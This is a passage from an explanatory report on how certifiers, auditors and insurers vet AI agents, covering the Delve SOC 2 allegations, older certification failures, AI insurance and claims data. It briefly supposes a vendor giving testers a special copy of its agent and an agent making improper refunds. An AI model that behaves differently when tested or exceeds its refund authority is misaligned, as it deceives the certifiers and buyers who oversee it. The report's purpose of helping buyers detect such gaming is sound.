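Reputation has some effect even in difficult markets. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices in Gujarat, but false reporting was still widespread. They also suggest that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, though they add that recent American experience shows having few firms is not enough without regulation. The three large rating agencies had reputations to protect, but many of the mortgage investments they gave top ratings still collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

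A certifier's good early record can become misleading. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds trust with accurate ratings and later profits from inflated ones. Edelman's results for TRUSTe show a similar-looking decline, though he attributes it to the sites that joined and does not show that TRUSTe planned it. New AI certifiers have a strong reason to be careful now because they expect the market to grow. Buyers should not assume they will stay careful once they have thousands of customers and growth slows.

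Edelman suggests two ways to hold certifiers more accountable for their mistakes. Regulators could publish complaints about certified companies, and courts could hold a certifier liable if it failed to take reasonable care. At the time of his study, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. A retailer can check whether an AI certifier's terms contain a similar clause.

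## Certificates that were valid on paper and false in fact

A buyer can end up with a wrong certificate because the certifier is lenient, because the supplier deceives an assessor who means to be strict, or because the assessor follows every rule without examining the part that later fails. The result is paper compliance, in which the documents satisfy an assessor but what they describe is not true. The case closest to AI agents is a dispute over SOC 2 reports that became public in March 2026. Courts and investigators have established much more about three older cases, which concern breast implants, a garment factory and a dam.

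### How a SOC 2 report is produced

A SOC 2 examination should give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, according to the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The finished report has up to five parts, and its value depends on who writes each one:

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
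| Auditor's report | The accountant | The scope, the period and the opinion |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the company's own description is accurate |
| System description | The company, sometimes with help | The product, the suppliers and the security measures |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls, and the accountant writes the tests and results | How the accountant checked each control, and any exceptions |
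| Other information | The company | For example, its explanation of why a control failed |

The company chooses whether the report covers availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly) in addition to security. The company then lists its controls, which might include removing departing staff's access to the refund system within a day. To test this, the accountant could pick 20 leavers and compare their last day at work with the date the system closed their accounts. If nobody left during the period, the accountant can't test whether the control worked and has to state this in the results.

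Dozens of companies sell software to speed up the process. It can collect evidence automatically from a client's systems, so the client doesn't have to send folders of screenshots. Most of these vendors cannot sign a report because they are not accountancy firms, so some refer their clients to firms that can. In February 2026, a month before the accusations against Delve, the Journal of Accountancy warned that a few small firms in such networks might be signing very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes with those firms, told the magazine that anyone could compare five of those firms' reports and find them identical apart from the client's logo.

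An accountant who gets most clients from one software vendor has a reason to keep that vendor happy. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes contract terms that can threaten an accountant's independence, such as a fee the vendor sets when it sells the examination as part of a package, a fixed deadline, or a charge for access to evidence. Vendors may also promise clients a clean result, and accountants are responsible for vendors' promises about the accountants' services. If no safeguard deals with a serious threat, the accountant should turn down the work.

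The profession had known about these risks for years. According to Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*, a December 2022 alert told peer reviewers that accountants might rely on the software's information without checking that it was complete and accurate. Grant Thornton reported that the AICPA had also observed some vendors' websites listing auditors who did not appear to be licensed.

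### Delve

Two MIT students left university to found Delve in 2023. The company sells software that helps clients prepare for SOC 2 examinations and for certification against ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. It raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve's customers received SOC 2 reports with favourable opinions on their security controls and showed the reports to buyers.

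In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve of helping to fake those reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed files linked from a Google spreadsheet that Delve had left public until December 2025. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts.

DeepDelver alleges that the accountants who signed the reports examined almost nothing. The group's most quoted figure is that 493 of 494 reports contained the same sentence about software that scans devices. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* wrongly gives this as the number of near-identical reports. The repeated sentence is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from the system description, which a software vendor may legitimately help a company to write.

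The test results are stronger evidence, because the accountant has to write them. The files included 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period instead of a single day. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all of them. According to every report, the accountant could not test the control on security incidents because none had occurred, and the company had not lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff. The conclusion about cyber insurance was that there had been no cyber incidents, although an accountant can check whether a company has insurance even if no incident has occurred.

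Some companies do go three months without losing a customer, but it is very unlikely that all of them would. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000:

0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017

Several drafts already contained test results and a favourable opinion but still had blanks for the customer's description, network diagram and signature. DeepDelver concludes that someone wrote the opinions before the evidence arrived. The blanks don't quite prove this, since Delve's software could already have held other evidence about the customer, and an accountant can rewrite a draft. DeepDelver says it compared drafts with published reports, including one for a company called Ziina, and found that the text differed only in the accountant's signature. The group shows only a few of these comparisons, so they are less persuasive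 than the 259 identical sets of results.

There is less public evidence on whether the customers' controls worked. According to DeepDelver's article, written by someone who worked for one of the customers, Delve's software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings, a list of ten risks and records of three security exercises, each of which a customer could accept with a click. Delve also allegedly marked security checks as passed for employees who had not done them. By the writer's own account, the customer helped to mislead its buyers. It told them it had carried out a penetration test, in which someone tries to break into a system, when it had only run an automated scan, and it adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate.

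Delve denies the accusations. In December 2025 its chief executive told customers that their reports were valid and that the exposed links led to drafts. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports. In a later statement, Delve said that it does not fake evidence, that its templates help customers prepare, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software and treats the accusations as proven, reports that in April the founders blamed a "malicious actor" who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken internal data. The founders' account of the leak, even if true, would not explain why the test results were identical.

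If the accountants alone decided what the reports concluded, as Delve's defence holds, they would have to explain how 259 examinations produced the same results. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both operated from India behind American addresses. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. For a SOC 2 report, it matters whether the firm that signed it held a licence and whether its staff did the tests; an overseas office is not evidence of a bad audit.

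The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve offered its customers free penetration tests and new audits, and promised to label its templates more clearly. It described the new auditors as "AICPA-accredited", but the AICPA doesn't accredit SOC 2 auditors. The Journal of Accountancy gives "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential.

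IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that customers that relied on Delve's reports may also be legally liable if those reports are flawed. At least one lawsuit already connects Delve to a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. According to an article on ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, the suit also names Delve and a software supplier that had gone through Delve for its certifications. Other Mercor suits do not involve Delve. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists one, filed on 1 April, that names only Mercor. Even if the plaintiffs proved that a report was worthless, that would not show that a proper audit would have prevented the breach. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations.

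On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It promises action against members who broke professional standards and says it helps state boards deal with unlicensed firms. It cannot take such action against a software company.

The AICPA also changed its advice to peer reviewers. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly quick examinations, may pick about five files from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer would probably class the work as "nonconforming", which can force the firm to make changes. This should catch copied reports, but perhaps not quickly. Pearlman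 notes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, so a new firm could sign hundreds of reports before anyone compares them.

A buyer could have made the same comparison much sooner. A retailer with several software suppliers may hold two or three SOC 2 reports signed by the same accounting firm. If the reports for a payroll company and a refund agent's vendor show identical tests and results, the retailer should ask the firm why. It can also ask a vendor for the document behind a single claim. DeepDelver's author writes that some buyers never opened the company's SOC 2 report, while others asked for proof, such as the penetration test report. The company couldn't supply it and lost several sales.

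### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system before the company could put the CE marking on the implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, in 1997.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Its auditors examined the quality system and the documents describing the implants. They did not inspect PIP's business records or test any finished implants.

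The documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV Rheinland. Staff removed the evidence before each visit and put it back afterwards. Volkswagen's software later hid the cars' excess emissions automatically when it detected an emissions test.

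French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then around 300,000 women had PIP implants, and many later had them removed. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. PIP was insolvent, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who asked for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have found the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body, and the court answered in February 2017:

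- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The purpose of its work was to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim compensation from it.

A notified body that never looks at invoices is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. But requiring it to audit every manufacturer as a suspected fraudster would make certification much more expensive, even though most are honest. As a compromise, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

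Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months after the ruling. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and allowed many other women to claim compensation. The auditors' legal responsibility for the same visits therefore depended partly on where a patient sued.

Purchase records would have exposed the fraud. For example, a hypothetical company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its invoices show only eight tonnes, the rest must have come from somewhere else. A laboratory could also have tested an implant bought from a hospital, where PIP's staff could not have swapped it.

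Both checks would work for an AI agent. If vendor B's certificate names an expensive model, the retailer's auditor could compare the number of requests the agent handled with the bills from the model's developer. That would make it hard for the vendor to hide that it had sent most requests to a cheaper model. The auditor could also test the agent through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the vendor when.

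### Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in a multi-storey building in Karachi, mostly for the German discount retailer KiK. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certifier accredited for this work, certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions owned by the American organisation Social Accountability International. The standard covers wages, working hours, child labour, and health and safety.

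RINA hired a Pakistani company to inspect the factory and issued the certificate based on that company's report. SA8000 covered fire exits and emergency equipment. Survivors later told reporters that managers had known when inspectors were coming and coached workers on what to say.

On 11 September, about three weeks after RINA issued the certificate, a fire killed more than 250 people at the factory. Locked doors and barred windows trapped many workers, and a wooden floor that the owners had added without permission helped the fire spread. Pakistani investigators first suspected an electrical fault, but in 2020 a court convicted two men of starting the fire because the owners had refused to pay extortion money. Arson does not explain why so many workers were trapped, since a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts.

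RINA denies responsibility for the deaths. It held talks with victims' representatives in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but these ended in 2020 without a settlement. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay $5.15 million in compensation. A German court dismissed a separate claim against KiK in 2019 because the families had sued too late, so it didn't decide who should have noticed the exits.

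Someone who arrived unannounced during a shift and tried every door would probably have seen the danger within an hour. The inspectors could also have compared the building with its approved plans, which would have revealed the extra floor, and interviewed workers away from the factory. SA8000 already had the right requirement, so none of this needed a better standard. RINA was accredited, but it based its decision on a subcontractor's report of a visit that the managers could prepare for. Buyers should ask who carried out an assessment as well as who signed the certificate.

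### The Brumadinho dam

Dam I at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, held tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore. Brazilian rules required regular declarations from engineers that the dam was stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, signed such declarations in June and September 2018.

Its engineers examined the right thing. They calculated the dam's factor of safety, which compares the strength of the material with the load on it:

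factor of safety = available strength / load

At a safety factor of 1, the dam is on the point of failure. Tailings can suddenly lose strength and flow like a liquid if the load changes too quickly for water to drain from them. The engineers also calculated the factor for this case and got 1.09, so the strength exceeded the load by only 9%.

In an email in May 2018, one of the engineers told colleagues that the dam would probably fall below the minimum of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they would then be unable to sign, which would stop work at the mine. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway. Their report used a lower minimum, which the dam met.

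The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, four months after the second declaration, and killed 270 people. Many were Vale workers eating lunch in a canteen below the dam. An expert panel appointed through Vale's lawyers concluded that the tailings had suddenly liquefied, without visible warning signs that more frequent inspections might have caught.

Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020. They allege that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD for the September declaration after another engineering firm, Tractebel, refused to sign one. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities about $7 billion. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle the US Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams. Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 the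 compulsory minimum.

TÜV SÜD's technical report already contained the figure that would have exposed the problem. A declaration that a dam is "stable" doesn't show whether its safety factor is 1.09 or 2. An independent engineer who saw the factor, the minimum, and the date that minimum was chosen would have had good reason to object. Vale's correspondence with Tractebel would have been a second warning, if the prosecutors' account is correct.

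AI testers can move a threshold in the same way. Suppose a vendor's agent makes improper refunds in 0.4% of trials and the certifier's limit is 0.1%. The certifier could raise the limit to 0.5% and issue a certificate that looks the same as any other. The retailer should ask for the measured rate, the limit, and evidence that the certifier set the limit before the test. It should also ask whether another assessor has refused to certify the agent.

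### Comparing the causes

Each case had more than one cause, and the same cause did not matter equally in all four:

| Case | Deception by the certified company | What the assessor left out | Warning of visits | Pressure on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 reports from Delve's customers (alleged) | Customers accepted ready-made evidence | The tests themselves | Not at issue | The accountants may have depended on Delve for clients |
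| PIP | Staff hid the industrial silicone | Purchase records and finished implants | All eight visits announced | No clear evidence |
| Ali Enterprises | Managers coached workers, according to survivors | Apparently, whether people could get out | Managers knew in advance, according to survivors | No clear evidence beyond the usual commercial incentive |
| Brumadinho | Disputed in court | Little, but the declaration did not show the narrow margin | Not at issue | An engineer expected Vale to push for a signature |

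PIP was able to deceive its auditors because the audits were narrow in scope and the company knew when they would happen. It could fake the documents it showed to auditors, but it would have been much harder to also fake its suppliers' invoices and an implant already in a hospital. Evidence from a third party is therefore especially useful against fraud.

Unannounced visits might have saved lives in Karachi, but they would have done little at Brumadinho, where the engineers already had the important number and needed protection from a client that wanted their signature. The arrangement tested in Gujarat, in which someone other than the client assigned and paid the auditor, comes closer to providing that protection. But even with complete independence, TÜV Rheinland would not have known what was in the implants unless its auditors tested some.

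AIUC-1 testing includes attacks on a live agent, which address part of the scope problem but don't remove AIUC's interest in keeping the vendor as a customer. The attacks also protect less against deception if the vendor supplies a special copy of the agent for the test. Buyers should ask which of the four causes a new safeguard addresses, and what the scheme does about the other three.

These cases show how certification can fail but not how often it does. They are well known because people died, products failed or someone leaked documents, and accurate certificates don't lead to court judgments. Three of the four come from industries where a single failure can injure many people, so journalists and prosecutors had strong reasons to investigate. Pawlicki believes that most companies hire credible firms for their SOC 2 examinations. She may well be right, but she gives no figures. The AICPA's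 new comparisons will not provide a general rate either if reviewers mainly make them at firms that already look suspicious.

To estimate how often certificates or audits are false, someone has to check a set that wasn't chosen for known failures, as Edelman did for TRUSTe and the researchers did in Gujarat.

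## What insurers can learn and enforce

Insurers can test certificates against a less biased set of cases, because their records include customers that never had a problem. An insurer that covered enough AI agents with and without certificates could compare the cost of claims between the two groups. It would also have a reason to act on the result, since it pays for some of the losses.

### How an insurer can use a certificate

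Suppose vendor B applies for a policy that pays out when its refund agent causes a loss. The insurer could make an AIUC-1 certificate a condition of cover. The insurer would spend little on checking, but it would treat a vendor that barely passed the same as one that passed easily.

The insurer could instead use the certificate to set the premium. If it expected $20,000 a year in claims from an uncertified agent and $12,000 from a certified one, it could offer a discount of up to $8,000, and vendors would seek certification if it cost less than the discount. An insurer that sees the test results behind the certificate can price more precisely. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC says audit results affect both the price of its insurance and whether a vendor can get it.

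A certificate can also support the vendor's answers on its insurance application. The insurer might ask whether a person approves every refund above $200, and the vendor might answer yes because its auditor checked that control. If the answer is false and the truth would have changed the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its first day and paying no claims.

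### The argument that insurers will demand honest standards

An insurer that trusts a lenient certificate charges too little and loses money, so it has a reason to want strict ones. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argue more broadly that insurers can regulate behaviour better than governments. In a short version published by the Cato Institute, they write that good rules require information, and that government regulators have no general advantage in getting it and are not paid for performance. According to Jotwell's review of their work, insurers also build large databases to price risks, and competition motivates them to reduce those risks.

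The classic example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866. A year earlier, boilers on the steamboat Sultana had exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. The company inspected boilers before insuring them, kept inspecting them afterwards, and spent much of its premium income on inspections. Its engineers also wrote specifications for safer boilers, which influenced the national code that American mechanical engineers published in 1915.

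Underwriters Laboratories also began with insurers' money. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago for insurers who feared that the new electric lights would start fires. He opened a testing laboratory the next year with their support. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding, so the laboratory came to depend on the companies whose products it tested. Insurers can therefore help start a useful standard, but they may not keep paying for it.

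Both examples suited insurance well. Boilers exploded hundreds of times a year in late nineteenth-century America, the damage was obvious, and a boiler was usually the same machine at the next inspection. An AI agent, by contrast, can change overnight, and a retailer using one may never notice its mistakes. Better steel and state safety laws also helped make boilers safer, so the improvement was not all due to the insurer.

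### The argument that insurers mostly limit damage

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think these hopes for insurance are too optimistic. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. In their view, insurers' inspections, discounts and similar measures almost always only offset that effect.

Suppose that without insurance, vendor B has a 2% chance of causing a serious loss each year. Once insured, it tests its agent less and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer then requires a certificate, which lowers the chance to 2.2%. The insurer can truthfully report that certification cut the risk by more than a quarter, but the retailer is still slightly worse off than if the vendor had never bought insurance.

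Insurers may also fail to recover what they spend on reducing risk. If one insurer pays for research into safer agents, its competitors can use the results for free. A vendor can switch insurers after a year, before the first insurer has recovered the cost of helping it. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the argument to AI and predict that liability insurers are unlikely to price cover in ways that make companies reduce safety risks.

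Trout (2026) replies to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for AIUC but did the research before joining. He accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if companies were already too careless without it. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn. AI developers may similarly spend too little on safety research because competitors share the benefits.

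Cyber insurance offers some support to both sides. Trout reports that insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires but now also scan customers' systems continuously. He says they have also agreed on a few controls to require, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But he also describes insurers providing lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce legal claims but leave the customer open to the same attack again.

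Contract terms can also weaken an insurer's interest in safety. If vendor B's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, its liability insurer has little reason to care about larger losses. Trout and the sceptics agree that insurance needs help from public policy, and Trout recommends transparency rules and clearer liability.

### AI insurance in 2026

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman (Fortune, 2025). Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, gives a funding figure of $40 million, which may include the first $15 million. AIUC claims that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

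In February 2026 AIUC issued an insurance policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the policy and calls it the first for an AI agent. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an agent, since Munich Re began insuring the performance of AI models in 2018 and Armilla started selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025.

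Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Many ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to their general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The data company Verisk wrote these clauses, including a narrower version that excludes only claims such as defamation. The clauses are optional, so two retailers with similar policies could have quite different cover. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for directors' and professional liability policies.

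These exclusions matter more for some agents than others. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so a retailer that lost money on improper refunds would normally need another policy to cover the loss anyway. The retailer should check whether its cyber, crime and professional liability policies also have AI exclusions.

Some insurers also want evidence of how a company manages AI. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the insurance broker Willis, which found that companies without documented AI governance now face refusals at renewal. Insurers are asking for warranties, or formal promises, about AI as well. A company could probably satisfy a demand for documents with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the insurer would still know little about what the company's AI agents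 do.

Another problem for insurers is that many companies may depend on the same model or agent platform, so one fault could affect them all. In its submission to a Financial Stability Board consultation on AI adoption by financial institutions, AIUC raises this problem and recommends tracking how many institutions share each component, along with the value and speed of the transactions their agents can make. It also warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

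Suppose an insurer covers 200 retailers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects two claims, costing $200,000 in total. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more claims is only about 1 in 25,000. But if one fault in a shared model would cause all the losses, there is a 1% chance of 200 claims at once, costing $20 million. The expected cost is the same in both cases, and the insurer could not tell from 200 valid certificates which case it is in.

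### The Cyber Essentials claims data

The closest evidence of a link between certification and losses comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for protection against common internet attacks. Certified organisations must have five kinds of technical control. At the basic level, a certifier reviews the organisation's own answers, and at the higher "Plus" level it also tests the systems. UK-based organisations with a turnover below £20 million can receive £25,000 of cyber insurance with their certificate if it covers the whole organisation.

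Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the UK government, cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure based on 2022 claims data: certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In 2024 a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim, and that the government could now prove the scheme works.

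The figures do not prove that, because careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless firms have a 5% chance, whether or not they hold a certificate. Only careful firms apply, and one in five of the uncertified firms is also careful. The uncertified firms then have an average claim rate of 4.2%:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

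Certified firms would make 76% fewer claims, although the certificate changed nothing.

Some of the real difference probably comes from this kind of selection. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, so certified organisations are a small and unusual group. In Pye Tait's survey, certified and formerly certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait suggests that they may have been more inclined towards security from the start, or overconfident in their answers.

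There is also evidence that the controls themselves help. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. This makes a real effect plausible, but it doesn't show how many firms adopted the controls because of the certificate.

The minister also said that organisations have fewer incidents at suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified. Of the organisations that answered Pye Tait's question about this, only 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

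If certified firms claim less often, an insurer can charge them less without knowing whether certification made them careful or they were careful already. But a large discount would attract careless firms that can pass the assessment, and the difference in claims might then shrink, so the insurer has to keep checking the claims data. A government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification itself reduces claims, because careless firms would have to be certified too.

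An insurer could run a trial to measure how certification affects claims. It would offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of the customers willing to take part, then compare claims between those who received the offer and those who did not. It would have to keep firms that declined the offer in the first group, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.

### How many customers an insurer needs

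Even a well-designed trial needs a lot of customers. Suppose 2% of uncertified firms make a claim each year and certification halves that to 1%. An insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. Standard tables give multipliers of 0.84 and 1.96 for these choices. If p₁ and p₂ are the two claim rates, the number of firms needed in each group is:

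n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The insurer would therefore need about 4,600 firms, and would expect roughly 46 claims from one group and 23 from the other. The same formula gives very different numbers for other kinds of event:

| Yearly rate without and with certification | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
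| 2% and 0.4% | About 720 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | About 23,500 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | About 235,000 |

An effect as large as the 80% reported for Cyber Essentials would show up fairly quickly, as the second row shows. But these numbers are minimums. If only half of the firms accepted free certification, the difference between the groups would halve, and the trial would need more than four times as many firms. Claims with a shared cause would raise the number further. The insurer could follow fewer firms for several years, but AIUC-1 changes every quarter and agents change more often, so it would be averaging results across different versions of the standard and different products.

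Rare losses are the hardest to study and may matter most. A 2% chance of a $50,000 loss costs an insurer $1,000 a year on average, while a 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss costs $10,000. An insurer could therefore learn a lot about small claims and still be guessing at most of its expected cost.

Insurers can make useful estimates without many past losses. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. Even without such tests, he reports, American nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. One good forecast is encouraging, but it does not show that insurers will be equally accurate about AI.

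Insurers could also learn faster from near misses, which happen more often than incidents. AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could reasonably have led to an incident but did not, for example because a control worked or someone intervened. If the yearly rate were 20% for uncertified firms and 10% for certified ones, about 200 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. However, certified firms may keep better logs and so report more near misses, which would make certification look harmful. The insurer would need to count near misses the same way in both groups.

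### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. ICS answered yes to a question on the application about whether it required multifactor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access. Its president signed the application and a separate statement about MFA.

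The $1 million policy began on 4 April. In May, attackers installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Reed Smith (2022) reports that this was apparently ICS's second such attack in two years. Browne Jacobson explains that Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA only for its firewall, not for its servers or other systems. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, saying it would not have issued it had it known this.

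The two companies settled the case within two months. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, with no cover for anyone's past, present or future claims. ICS therefore lost its insurance for an attack that had already happened, and a customer harmed by the attack could no longer seek compensation under the policy, even though the customer had not signed anything.

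The court never decided whether the answer was false. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* suggests that Travelers might have had difficulty winning. ICS did use MFA somewhere, and the dispute was over how much a "yes" on the form covered. Vendor B could face a similar dispute if it stated that a person approves all refunds above $200 but required approval only for card refunds, not store credit.

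A certificate may not protect a vendor that gives a wrong answer in good faith. In many American states, an insurer can rescind a policy over an important false statement even if the applicant believed it. British law is more lenient about honest mistakes by businesses. If the insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £20,000 had it known the truth, it can pay half the claim. It can still cancel the policy if it would have refused cover.

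Rescission gives vendors a strong reason to answer an insurer's questions carefully, but an insurer that can cancel a policy after a loss may accept premiums from everyone and investigate only those who claim. A check before the policy starts is much more useful to a buyer. A retailer that relies on vendor B's insurance should ask whether the insurer can rescind over an honest mistake, and whether the retailer would keep its cover if the vendor had lied.

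### Loss data to request from a scheme owner

An insurer that plans to offer a discount for a certificate should ask the scheme owner for records it can match to claims. For AIUC-1, AIUC is well placed to supply them because it runs the tests and sells insurance, but it does not appear to have published loss figures for certified agents. The request should include:

- Every applicant, including those that failed or withdrew. The insurer can then see whether the assessment rejects anyone and follow what happened to those it rejected.
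- The version of the standard, the agent, its underlying model and its tools, with the dates on which each certificate started, lapsed or was suspended.
- How much each agent did. Ten losses in a million refunds and ten losses in 10,000 refunds suggest very different risks, so the insurer needs the number of actions, their total value and the largest one allowed.
- Every known loss, including those too small for a claim, with the full amount before any deductible or policy limit.
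- Near misses, with the rule for counting them and the control or person that prevented the loss.
- The cause and type of each failure. AIUC's submission proposes common categories, which separate, for example, a fault in the model from a badly configured tool or a failure of human oversight.
- The time it took to detect each failure, stop the agent and reverse its actions.
- The last test results before each loss, and any change to the agent since that test. These show whether the test missed the fault or the vendor introduced it later.
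- The models, platforms and data sources that certified agents share.

The scheme owner will have little information about agents that never applied, so the insurer has to collect the same data from its uncertified customers or pool records with other insurers. AIUC notes that sharing incident data requires safeguards for personal information, legal privilege and security. An insurer could remove customers' names and still keep the details it needs to compare certified and uncertified agents.

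A new scheme will have few losses to report, and an insurer shouldn't penalize it for that. But the scheme's owner already knows how many applicants failed, and if it refuses to disclose that number, the insurer would have a good reason to withhold a premium discount.

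## How governments recognise and police private certifiers

An insurer that distrusts a certificate can refuse a discount, but a government can decide whose certificates count under the law. A certifier with this status borrows some of the state's authority, so the government needs ways to check its work and to withdraw the status if the work is poor. American testing laboratories, European notified bodies and American hospital accreditors all have such a status, on different terms:

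| | Testing laboratories (US workplace safety) | Notified bodies (EU AI Act) | Hospital accreditors (US Medicare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may certify | Laboratories independent of employers, manufacturers and vendors | Bodies independent of the provider and its competitors | National accreditors with requirements at least as strict as Medicare's |
| Admission | Review by the regulator, then public comment | Assessment by a national authority; other countries and the European Commission can object | Review by the Medicare agency, with public comment |
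| Checks | Audits of the laboratory | Monitoring by the national authority; the Commission can investigate | State inspectors revisit a sample of hospitals |
| Loss of status | Revocation, with a right to a hearing | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal | Probation, then removal |

### Testing laboratories

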